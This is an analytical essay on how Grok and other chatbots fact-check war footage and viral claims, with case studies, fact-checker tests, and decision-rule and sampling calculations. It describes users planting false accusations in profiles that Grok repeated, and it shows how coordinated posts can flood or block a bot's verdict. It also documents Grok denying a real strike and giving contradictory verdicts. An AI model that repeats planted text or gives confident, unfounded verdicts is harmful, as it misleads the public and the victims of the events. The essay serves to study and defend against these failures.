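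One of Grok's Kabul replies included the caveat that the news came only from Iranian state media, "with no independent verification possible". That should have kept Grok from denying the strike, because if nobody could verify it independently, the lack of verification was no evidence against it. Caution about the source was justified, since AP and Amnesty International have both described how the Iranian authorities used the victims for propaganda. That is a reason to attribute the report to the authorities and doubt their numbers, but it isn't evidence that the strike never happened.

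A bot also has to search where the evidence would appear. The New Lines journalist learned of the strike from Telegram channels, where Iranians post eyewitness videos, and many early reports were in Persian. A bot that searches X in English or Spanish could miss both. It needs to estimate who would have published by now, and whether its search would have reached them, before it treats a lack of reports as evidence against a claim.

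The resemblance to older attacks was weak evidence too. Rubble, smoke and a crowd appear in almost any video of a bombed school, so they do little to distinguish Peshawar from Minab. A claim that footage is recycled implies that an earlier copy exists, which is much easier to check. Soch Fact Check found an earlier copy, but Grok, when asked for one, produced a news broadcast with different pictures. A bot that had to link to the earlier copy before calling a video old could not honestly have posted the Peshawar or Kabul replies.

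Grok also treated the claim that the video was old as support for "no strike on an Iranian school". Even if the clip had come from Peshawar, the school in Minab could still have been in ruins, because people often illustrate real events with the wrong pictures.

A bot that believed every post about Minab would also have failed. New Lines described an image that users said showed a failed Iranian missile launch near the school, although it came from Zanjan, some 800 miles away. Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that RTVE's fact-checkers traced to Google's AI tools. Suspicion was reasonable on 28 February, but Grok had no evidence that justified a denial.

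### A fake that Grok called real

ASL19 documented the opposite mistake in the same war. A widely shared AI-generated video appeared to show many Iranian missiles falling on Tel Aviv, with no sound when they hit. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, and gave it a specific date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza and denied any connection with Iran.

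Searching for confirmation would not have exposed this fake, because Iran really was firing missiles at Israel and there were plenty of reports about it. Those reports were evidence of the attacks but not of the clip's authenticity. Grok may have counted them in the fake video's favor, much as it seems to have counted a lack of reports against the genuine video from Minab. In both cases, Grok failed to examine the video itself.

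PolitiFact lists several signs of AI-generated video, including suspiciously quiet background sound and a length of about eight seconds, the limit of some generators. It also recommends checking for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's tools add. The watermark is strong evidence that a video is fake, but its absence means little because not every AI tool adds it. A bot that replied "no watermark, so it's real" would be confirming a video on thin evidence, the same mistake as the Minab denial.

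ASL19's review also includes Gaza footage that Grok identified as recent and from Tehran, and an AI-generated gathering around a cardboard cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei that Grok called real for some users and fabricated for others. The review covers only failures, so it can't show how often Grok gets war footage wrong or which of the two errors is more common.

### The decision rule applied to both videos

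To apply the rule from the first section to both videos, suppose that a wrong affirmation does 10 units of harm, a wrong denial 20 and a hedge 1. The wrong denial does more harm here because it tells readers that real attacks didn't happen, and in Minab it also turned them against accurate reporting. With these values, the bot should say "true" only when p is above 0.90 and "false" only when p is below 0.05.

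For the Minab video, we start at even odds and allow for the failed search as before. We also assume, generously to Grok, that the resemblance to an older attack was twice as likely if the clip was recycled than if it was genuine, which gives p = 0.31. For the missile video, we again start at even odds, raise them by half because Iran was attacking Israel, and divide them by ten for the silence and the strange rain-like pattern, which gives p = 0.13.

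| Video | p that it is what the post claims | Expected cost of "true" | Expected cost of "false" | Cost of a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school | 0.31 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Missiles over Tel Aviv | 0.13 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 1 |

The bot should hedge on both, though the second hedge should lean toward "fake". The best replies stay the same if the harm of a wrong denial is lowered to 10, which makes the two errors equally harmful. For Minab, the denial would become the better choice only if a hedge did more than six times the harm assumed here.

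To justify a verdict of "false" after the failed search, the bot needed evidence about 17 times as likely if the clip was old as if it was new. An earlier copy of the video would easily have met that standard, but a silver car and some smoke fell far short of it.

### What Grok could have posted

In the first hours, before anyone had matched the building, the evidence supported something like this:

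> "I can't confirm this video yet. The US and Israel are striking Iran today, and Iranian officials say a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. I don't know where this clip was filmed or who hit the school. Iran's internet is mostly down, so few outside reports are available. Finding an earlier copy of the clip would show it's old, and matching it to satellite images of the school would show it's from Minab."

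This withholds a verdict on the video but still gives readers the report, its source and why there are few other reports. If the bot had searched for earlier copies and found none, it should have said so, but it should not have implied a search it hadn't done.

The reply was right for only a few hours. Suppose that a careful match between the video and satellite images is 50 times as likely if the footage really is from Minab. Even from the low starting point of 0.31, p rises to about 0.96, and the expected cost of "true" falls to about 0.4, less than the cost of a hedge. Once the bot could find and check one of the geolocations, it should have switched:

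> "This is real. The building matches satellite images of Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The death toll comes from Iranian officials and may change. Nobody has yet shown who fired."

The last sentence had to stay longer. Israel's military said on 3 March that it knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, and the US defense secretary said the next day that his department was investigating.

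## Contradictory and revised verdicts: the 2025 airport video and Full Fact's repeat tests

Grok gave different users three locations for the Minab video. In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, it had contradicted itself on a larger scale when hundreds of people asked about one AI-generated video of a ruined airport. A reader who sees only one answer can't tell that someone else got the opposite one, but xAI can compare the answers and could make the bot check for disagreement before it posts. Verdicts that change later are harder to judge, because a bot may revise a reply when better evidence appears or because a user objected.

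### One video, 312 answers

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected roughly 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict between Israel and Iran. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*.

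The airport clip had more than 6.8 million views. The user who posted it insisted it was real and dared people to ask Grok. When he tagged the bot himself, it called the clip "likely fabricated". Other users then tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 answers, some of which contradicted each other within the same minute. In some replies, Grok attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Tel Aviv's airport on 4 May. In others, it placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it described lettering in the video as reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport". The only text in the clip was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

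Before X showed a Community Note (a correction that users write and rate) under the clip, 31% of Grok's replies said that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Users could therefore repeat the question until Grok gave the answer they wanted. If each reply had a 34% chance of wrongly calling the damage real, someone who asked five times had an 87% chance of getting at least one such reply to screenshot, and someone who asked ten times had a 98% chance.

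The 34% applies to one very popular clip and is weak evidence about Grok's other war replies. Grok was much more consistent on at least one written claim, a post with over four million views which said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's answers and found that it consistently said it could not verify this. Withholding a verdict was defensible, but a better reply would have mentioned that the same user had made the same post earlier as an April Fool's joke.

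### Checking ten draws before posting

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on each attempt. To use such differences as a warning, the software privately generates several answers (called draws), groups those that mean the same thing, and posts a verdict only if enough of them agree.

Suppose Grok had sampled ten answers about the airport clip before replying, each with a 34% chance of being "real" and a 66% chance of being "fake". The table uses the harms assumed for war footage in the Minab case, 10 for a wrong affirmation and 1 for a reply without a verdict.

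| Rule for posting | Posts "real" (wrong) | Posts "fake" (right) | Withholds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the first draw | 34% | 66% | 0% | 3.40 |
| At least 6 of 10 agree | 8.4% | 77.3% | 14.3% | 0.98 |
| At least 7 of 10 agree | 2.2% | 54.1% | 43.7% | 0.66 |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 0.4% | 28.4% | 71.2% | 0.75 |
| At least 9 of 10 agree | 0.04% | 9.6% | 90.3% | 0.91 |

Posting the first draw is by far the worst rule. Requiring seven matching draws does best, and stricter rules suppress so many correct answers that the expected harm rises again. If the clip had been genuine and 34% of the draws had denied it, the error would have been a wrong denial, with a harm of 20, and the best threshold would have been eight. The difference between seven and eight is small in both cases, and most of the benefit comes from checking whether draws agree at all.

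The software also has to group answers that mean the same thing. The usual method is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the draws are spread across those groups. If pᵢ is the share of draws in group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Ten matching draws score 0. A split of six "fake", three "real, Tel Aviv" and one "real, Beirut" scores 0.90, and an even split among three groups would score 1.10.

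*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version for single claims. The researchers took 25 draws, used a second model to label each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and computed the entropy over those three groups. This is convenient but can hide disagreement. If ten draws about the Minab video gave Peshawar five times, Kabul four times and Minab once, nine would contradict the claim that the video shows Minab. The entropy would be only 0.33, and the denial would look fairly secure. Grouping the same draws by place would give 0.94, which correctly suggests that the model cannot identify where the video came from.

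### When all the draws are wrong

Disagreement among repeated answers is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the practice of comparing repeated answers to SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that checked several outputs for contradictions, and to a 2024 paper on semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues. That paper showed that semantic entropy could detect confabulations, a subset of false answers that are arbitrary and tend to change from one attempt to the next. Sampling misses errors that a model makes every time, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes, and each extra answer requires more computation.

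Tests on small models suggest that repeated errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered each question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, ten times. In about 12% of the cases where the model made something up, all ten answers were identical, so a check for disagreement would have missed the error.

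The problem is worse among errors that a model makes confidently. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten draws. The researchers also tested whether agreement could separate right from wrong answers when the model was at least 95% confident. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Agreement scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. A measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. That measure is taken inside the model, so xAI could compute it for Grok but outsiders can't.

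These models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the percentages may not apply to Grok. The weakness probably does, especially when all ten draws rely on the same copied posts. Agreement would be more informative if the bot ran a new search with different wording for each draw. The bot would still need to test separately whether it has enough evidence.

### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

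Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for changes in chatbots' answers over days instead of between draws. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterward. Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

That total of 39 isn't an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. It is the number of entries in the published list of mistakes, 33 from before publication and 6 from after, and one entry can cover several models. Grok appears in 23 of the first 33. Most entries involve fake or miscaptioned pictures that a chatbot accepted as real, as we would expect from a test built around claims that fact-checkers were about to debunk. The test can't measure how often the same chatbots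 deny true claims.

The models corrected some mistakes after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window changed its answer, as did those that had mistaken a Bengali-language Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok used Full Fact's article to correct its answer about an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances. But two Gemini models still identified as real a fake image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

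A correction can also introduce a new error. Grok first said that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok withdrew that claim but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. A chatbot that rewrites its whole reply can introduce errors into parts that were correct, so it would be safer to change only the part that the new evidence affects.

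The list contains only two mistakes that Grok repeated after publication, compared with 23 entries beforehand. An error may be missing from the second list because Grok declined to answer or because nobody repeated the question. Full Fact also had no comparison group, and other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, so not every improvement can be attributed to its articles.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the models through their APIs, which software developers use, and OpenAI said this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. The two versions can behave differently. In an October 2026 study of election questions, the developer versions of ChatGPT and Grok recommended candidates when told to choose, while the consumer versions initially declined, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.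 OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as a measure of image recognition. But a chatbot that can't open a picture should say so, and calling the picture real is a mistake however the user supplied it.

Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. This applies better to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro than to 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's latest generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro made two of the three Gemini errors that persisted after publication. Google also said that its own website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it about the results, when the fact-checks were already online. The retest is evidence that Gemini can find a published correction, but not of what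 Gemini would have said before one existed. X did not respond to Full Fact.

One entry on the list concerns a large fire near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026, which the Grok bot on X also misidentified. A user had posted video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed. When another user asked about a photograph of the scene, Grok repeatedly said that AI had generated it. Full Fact matched the video to footage the BBC had used and traced the photograph to a street near the station (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). Grok later apologized for misidentifying the video.

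In the repeat tests, ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow video in Tel Aviv. Its answer included a street, an Israeli news outlet and a date, 26 October 2024. One Gemini model labelled the footage old and also dated it to October 2024. Checking one company's model against another's would have made that month look more credible.

### How published fact-checks reach Grok's replies

A larger test of Grok on X gave worse results than Full Fact's. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, examined 46 viral items from the 2026 football World Cup. The researchers questioned Grok publicly from an account created for the purpose, so the objection about developer channels doesn't apply. Grok answered 107 of their 278 questions about whether something was real. They added 210 of its answers to other users and compared all 317 with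 Maldita.es' fact-checks.

| Type of content | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | 245 | 49.4% |
| Written claims | 72 | 95.8% |
| All | 317 | 59.9% |

Grok changed its verdict on the same item without new information, and it did not improve appreciably after a fact-check appeared. Most of its errors came from failing to detect that an image had been altered or made with AI. A few items accounted for many of the answers, which lowered the overall score. Weighting each item equally gives 66.8%. By either measure, there is a large gap between Grok's scores on pictures and on written claims. Its contradictions about the airport and its consistency about Qaani fit the same pattern.

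Grok sometimes finds fact-checkers' work. Factnameh analyzed a year of Grok replies that mentioned it, up to 27 August 2026. Mentions rose from 3 on 27 February to 147 on 28 February, the day of the Minab strike, and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had named Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*. The school in Minab was the main subject. Factnameh had begun tracing the footage to Minab within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

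Grok therefore cited a fact-checker in some threads about Minab and told people in others that the footage came from Kabul or Peshawar. The analysis doesn't show how often either happened, because Factnameh counted only the replies that named it. It also doesn't show how many users needed Factnameh's work and never saw it, or whether Grok always reported the findings correctly.

Fact-checkers' own websites may be part of the problem. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to read web pages, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. It recommends checking crawler settings and using ClaimReview, a standard format that labels the claim and the verdict for software. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that supplying selected evidence can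 help chatbots, while ordinary web search helped inconsistently.

### Revising for evidence and revising under pressure

On 7 March 2026, a user asked Grok whether a video of a missile destroying a building showed an Israeli attack. Grok replied that it showed a *mascletà*, a fireworks display held during Valencia's Fallas festival. The video showed an Israeli strike on Beirut in November 2024, according to laSexta's *Cuando la IA de Musk difunde bulos*.

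People who knew Valencia objected at once. Levante-EMV's *La IA de Musk viraliza otro bulo...y lo pagan las Fallas* (2026) describes how Grok repeated the claim to dozens of them and blamed three fireworks companies for the destruction. It was still doing so after 48 hours. One content creator counted 912 posts with the Valencia explanation, according to HuffPost's *La IA de Elon Musk lleva 48 horas defendiendo que el vídeo*, although Grok gave other answers in some threads. If that count is roughly right, ten repeated answers would probably have agreed on Valencia, and a consistency check would have missed the error.

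Grok then gave another wrong answer. Particle.news' *X's Grok Mislabels War Video as Valencia Fireworks Before Backtracking*, an aggregator's summary of other outlets' reports, says the change followed users' challenges. Grok placed the video in Tyre, in southern Lebanon, in early March 2026, and claimed that CNN and Euronews had verified it. EFE Verifica, the Spanish news agency's fact-checking service, had pointed to a 2024 Telegraph article that contained the same clip. Grok could not have got a March 2026 date from that article, so the objections seem to have led it to drop its first answer without giving it a sound basis for the second.

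Users sometimes supply good evidence, too. Que Onnda, drawing on EFE Verifica, reported that a user sent Grok the original sources of a photograph from Franco's Spain, which the bot had said was from the United States. Grok repeated its error. It corrected itself more than two hours later, after the user had put the photograph beside the one Grok had named, and hardly anyone saw the correction. The bot should have taken the sources into account the first time, whoever sent them.

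An objection without evidence should lower a bot's confidence only slightly, because people also object to correct replies they dislike. Suppose a bot is 90% sure of its verdict, and users object to 30% of its wrong verdicts and 20% of its right ones. One objection should lower its confidence to about 86%. Finding an earlier copy of the video might be 100 times as likely if the verdict is wrong, and that would lower the same 90% to about 8%. Twenty objections from people repeating one another should count for little more than one.

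Chatbots often give objections far more weight than that. In a University College London study, researchers asked 33 language models climate questions and then disagreed with their answers. The best models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 31–35%, according to l'Adige's *Meteo e clima, le IA danno ragione agli utenti anche quando sbagliano*. In about eight cases out of ten, the model changed its position after the first objection. Grok made the opposite mistake when it insisted on Valencia for two days, so telling chatbots to change their answers more or less readily would fix one problem but worsen the other.

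Requiring the bot to name its new evidence would address both. When users accused Grok of lying about Minab, it told them that it was "just updating on verification", as BOOM reported, which gives a reader nothing to check. A better revision of the Valencia reply would have been:

> "I was wrong to place this in Valencia. A news article from November 2024 contains the same clip, so it can't show this year's festival."

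If the bot can't fill in the second sentence, it should keep its verdict unless the objection exposes a gap in its evidence. In that case, it should withdraw the verdict without inventing a new one.

### Where to publish the correction

Even a well-reasoned revision does little good if it never reaches the people who read the first answer. The table compares five ways to publish a revision.

| Method | Who can see it | Main weakness | Status for Grok |
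|---|---|---|---|
| New reply | People who read further down the thread | The wrong reply stays up and keeps circulating | In use |
| Amended or deleted reply | Anyone who opens the original later | Screenshots survive, and a silent edit makes honest quotations look invented | Proposal |
| Notice to the asker | Everyone who asked about the claim | Bystanders don't receive it | Proposal |
| Time stamp on the evidence | Every reader of the original | It warns that a verdict may be stale but doesn't update it | X dates each post, but a "checked until" time is a proposal |
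| One shared record per claim | Everyone who asks later or follows a link to the record | One mistake reaches every thread | Proposal, though fact-checkers keep similar records |

Grok corrected the EFE and Glasgow errors in new replies. Amending the original reply would work better if the old wording stayed visible, crossed out, with the new evidence underneath. Deleting the original reply is worse for most errors, because someone who comes back to check the verdict finds nothing and may go on believing it.

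The easiest improvement is to put a time stamp in the text of the reply. "No outside confirmation found as of 3:10 p.m." would remain accurate after the evidence changed, unlike "no outside confirmation exists." X already dates every post, but readers of a screenshot may not see the date.

The Community Note on the airport clip worked somewhat like a shared record. It appeared in a screenshot at 2:39 p.m., and by 2:40 Grok was citing it. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still called the clip real in some replies. Wack and Warren point out that X displays only notes that call a post misleading. A shared record would also need to show "this is real" and "nobody knows yet."

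Maldita.es keeps public records that can do the last of these. In March 2026 it opened *¿Un misil impacta contra un rascacielos mientras un turista graba las vistas* (2026), a page on a video that supposedly showed a missile hitting a skyscraper in Dubai. The page gives the claim, the date and a prominent statement that the foundation has not yet verified the claim. Grok could link to a similar page in each thread, so that one update would change the current verdict for everyone who followed the link.

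A record of shared verdicts would also make careful checking more practical. Grok generated 312 separate answers about the airport clip, about 31 times as many as if it had generated ten to reach one shared verdict. It could use the computing saved to run fresh searches, and one person could spend half an hour comparing a video with satellite images for everyone who asks. The record would have to be organized by claim instead of by post, because the same clip can circulate with different captions, and the Minab post alone made three claims.

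A mistake in a shared verdict would reach everyone who asked. When the chatbot answered people separately, about a third of those who asked about the airport before the note appeared got a wrong affirmation. A shared answer would have given that affirmation to all of them or none. A shared verdict should therefore require stronger evidence than an individual reply does, and the record should show "not yet verified" until that evidence arrives.

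## Planted and coordinated posts as evidence

Some of what Grok reads on X comes from people who want it to give a wrong answer. In August 2026, users discovered that the bot would read out the text of an account's profile when asked. They filled profiles with false accusations against Elon Musk, xAI's founder, and with calls for violence, which Grok repeated in public replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that many of the posts soon disappeared but screenshots kept circulating.

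xAI had made no formal statement, so the explanation came from Grok, which blamed a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that a model has to process. On IBTimes UK's account, though, the profiles held accusations, and the instruction to repeat them came from whoever tagged the bot. Grok didn't need to be tricked into disobeying its own instructions. It posted strangers' words under its own name, without saying whose they were.

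Nobody in that incident was asking whether the accusations were true, but a fact-checking reply draws on the same kind of text. Anyone can write these posts, replies and other material, and some people now do so knowing that a bot may read them.

Text that users wrote for other purposes can also mislead the bot. In 2025, thousands of users asked Grok about new aerial footage on the news channel MSNBC, and for much of a week it wrongly told them that the footage was from 2017. Grok had cited a proposed Community Note that had not passed any check, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, though he later deleted his post. The note that helped Grok with the airport video was one that X had already displayed to readers. If a bot gives a proposed note the same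 weight as a displayed one, a single user can supply its evidence.

### One fabrication, many accounts

Organized campaigns can supply far more text than a few pranksters. In October 2026, an X account less than two months old, with few followers, posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. A network of 15 accounts shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and other users began sharing those new posts in replies to politicians and journalists. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reported that one video had roughly 857,000 views within a day.

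Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, identified the 15 accounts as bots and attributed the videos to Storm-1516, the name researchers use for a Russian influence operation. A search of X that afternoon could have returned 19 accounts making the same accusation, all relying on one source.

By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. That was reasonable moderation, but it also removed the easiest evidence that the remaining posts were copies. X could preserve that evidence by keeping a private record of where a removed video first appeared and letting Grok consult it.

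A similar fake appeared on 26 October, imitating a report by the Cleveland television station WOIO. It claimed that former staff had accused Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, of sexual assault. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026), a fact-check, compared time stamps and found that one widely shared copy went up more than seven and a half hours after the first known post. The fake opened with real footage from a WOIO presenter's 21 October report on an attack ad in the governor's race. The station's website had no similar story.

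NewsGuard, which rates news sites and regularly audits chatbots, published a report on the video the next day. Lead Stories quotes a passage in which NewsGuard judged from the video's format and spread that Storm-1516 appeared to be responsible. The video used the name and picture of a former intern, who said that any claims attributed to her were "completely made up", according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an AP report carried by MPR News.

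In *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, the journalist Craig Unger reports that he asked Grok about the accusations that week and that it called them a "fabricated narrative" from Storm-1516. Grok was right that the accusations were false, but it attributed them too firmly, since NewsGuard had written "appears" and Linvill had said "likely". The answer also shows little about how Grok would have handled the video in the first few hours, because researchers had already identified the operation it named. Unger, a sharp critic of Musk, adds that the false posts had far more views than the corrections, but he took those figures from Grok.

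### How chatbots handle state-backed falsehoods

These videos seem to have been meant for voters. Researchers also worry that governments are publishing material to influence what chatbots retrieve, and at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more as propagandists have used AI to write. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok passed on propaganda from sanctioned Russian entities, according to Indicator's *grokipedia applies a right wing filter to wikipedia*. Intent is hard to prove in any of these cases, but the bot needs the same defense whether or not a campaign targeted it.

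One campaign certainly got a false claim into a chatbot's answer. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread a video that imitated the French magazine Le Point and claimed that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. When asked about the claim, Meta AI attributed it to a report by Le Point, which had published no such story. Its warning that it had found no official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped after the first would have missed it.

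NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports an experiment conducted with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. The researchers took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots, including Grok. An answer counted as a debunk only if it began correctly, analyzed the premise or the sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

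Three-quarters is a good score for questions built around propaganda. But it doesn't measure how often a bot wrongly denies true claims, because every narrative was false and a bot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. Some of the narratives had also been circulating since December, so others had plenty of time to refute them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that chatbots give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those are the conditions in the first hours of a rumor on X, so a bot answering then would probably do worse.

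Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually improve when a user tells them to look at the evidence again. Bystanders on X won't do that, but the software could recheck the evidence itself before posting.

### Why twenty posts can be worth one

In the bridge example, five posts could amount to one witness, and a campaign can produce the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose that, before searching, the odds that an accusation is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The bot finds twenty posts that repeat it. Each is weak evidence, 1.5 times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If k is the number of independent origins behind the posts, then:

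odds after the search = 1/4 × 1.5ᵏ

| Independent origins behind the twenty posts | Odds that the accusation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| 9 | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 831 to 1 | 99.9% |

The posts could look the same in every row, so the bot often can't tell how many origins they have. It can still limit how much weight it gives to the number of posts by estimating how often someone floods X with a false claim of this kind. Suppose that one false accusation in ten gets at least twenty agreeing posts because somebody organized them. That many posts would then be at most ten times as likely for a true accusation as for a false one, even if every true accusation got them. Odds of 1 to 4 could therefore rise to at most 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. A thousand posts would not raise that limit if a campaign could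 produce them as easily as twenty.

If the bot must be 90% confident before it calls an accusation "true", the number of posts alone can never be enough once campaigns flood more than about 3% of false accusations with posts. The 3% figure depends on the odds that an accusation is true before any posts are counted, but some such limit applies wherever posts are easy to make.

### Flooding and manufactured dispute

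The bot should not rely on agreement among posts to decide whether to give a verdict. A campaign could flood it with matching posts and lead it into an error, and anyone who dislikes a true verdict could block it by posting enough denials to make the facts look disputed.

Planted posts can block a verdict more easily than they can reverse it. Suppose the bot, on good evidence, gives a true claim a 95% probability. It says "true" above 90% and "false" below 10%. If it treats each opposing post as independent evidence favoring "false" by 1.5 to 1, two posts lower the probability to 89% and the bot withholds its verdict. It would take 13 such posts to make the bot say "false".

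Someone who caused the damage a chatbot is asked about may be quite satisfied with the answer "accounts differ". After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine. A chatbot that withheld a verdict whenever sources conflicted would have told readers that responsibility was disputed. When NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six rejected the false premise, so they evidently did more than check whether sources agreed.

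The case for withholding a verdict assumes that the evidence is actually uncertain. If opponents can make it look uncertain with two posts, the bot will hedge most on the subjects where people are most willing to lie, and readers won't get answers that the evidence supports.

### Three possible defenses

*Counting independent origins* counters the easiest attacks. The software can group posts that share a video, a link or nearly the same wording, find the earliest one, and treat the group as a single source. In the example above, any number of copied denials would then lower the 95% only to 93%, and the bot would still rate the claim true.

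Counting origins fails when a campaign creates origins that look separate. AI can reword a post at almost no cost, and Storm-1516 stages videos with actors and replaces their faces. Two fabricated origins that the software fails to connect would still block the verdict. Grouping can also wrongly merge separate witnesses who used the same hashtag or shared a neighbor's photo alongside their own descriptions of the event. Counting origins makes an attack harder, but the bot also has to consider how much weight each origin deserves.

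A chatbot can weight each source by its record, measured by how much more likely the source is to report a claim if it is true than if it is false. If an outlet would report 60% of true accusations of a certain kind and 2% of false ones, its report multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by 30, which would raise the 20% probability in the example to 88%. An account that repeats every rumor it sees leaves the odds unchanged, and so do a hundred such accounts.

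Campaigns get around this by posing as outlets with an established record. The Brown video used WOIO's presenter and the false story about Ukrainian soldiers used Le Point's name, so a bot should give an outlet's weight only to what the outlet itself published. That check would have exposed the Brown video. A television station that had broadcast such a story a week before an election would almost certainly have it on its website, and rivals would have followed it up. The failed search was therefore strong evidence against the video, unlike the failed search for reports from Minab, where the internet was down.

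To weight evidence, a chatbot also has to find out where a figure came from. When the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited petition data. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful debunks. The sources may have misled it, or there may have been little else to retrieve on the harder questions.

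A chatbot needs stronger evidence before repeating an accusation against a named person because a mistake would do more harm. Suppose wrongly affirming an ordinary claim does 10 units of harm, wrongly affirming an accusation of a serious crime does 50, and hedging does 1. The probability needed to say "true" is then 90% for the ordinary claim and 98% for the accusation. If the bot starts at 20% and each independent origin multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, it would need 14 independent origins for the accusation instead of 9.

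The higher standard will leave some true accusations unconfirmed, because true accusations against powerful people often begin with one person whose account nobody else can confirm. It shouldn't make the bot quicker to say "false", since it is meant only to reduce the harm from wrongly affirming an accusation. Until the bot has enough evidence, it should withhold its verdict and leave out the details of the accusation, because "I can't verify that he did the following" repeats them to everyone reading the thread.

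The bot can often give a firm verdict on the post while saying less about the accusation. For the Brown video, a good reply would have been:

> "This isn't a real Cleveland 19 report. Its opening footage comes from the station's 21 October broadcast, which was about another candidate, and the station's website has no such story. I found no news outlet reporting these accusations."

The first sentence rests on evidence that copied posts can't change.

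### Source weights and eyewitnesses

One objection to source weighting is that it only moves the bias somewhere less visible. Somebody has to decide which outlets have a good record, and the bot then repeats that judgment in thousands of threads. If it favors large, established media, it also favors whoever controls them. NPR describes a recent study in Nature that found language models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers linked this to the government's control of the media and saw the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

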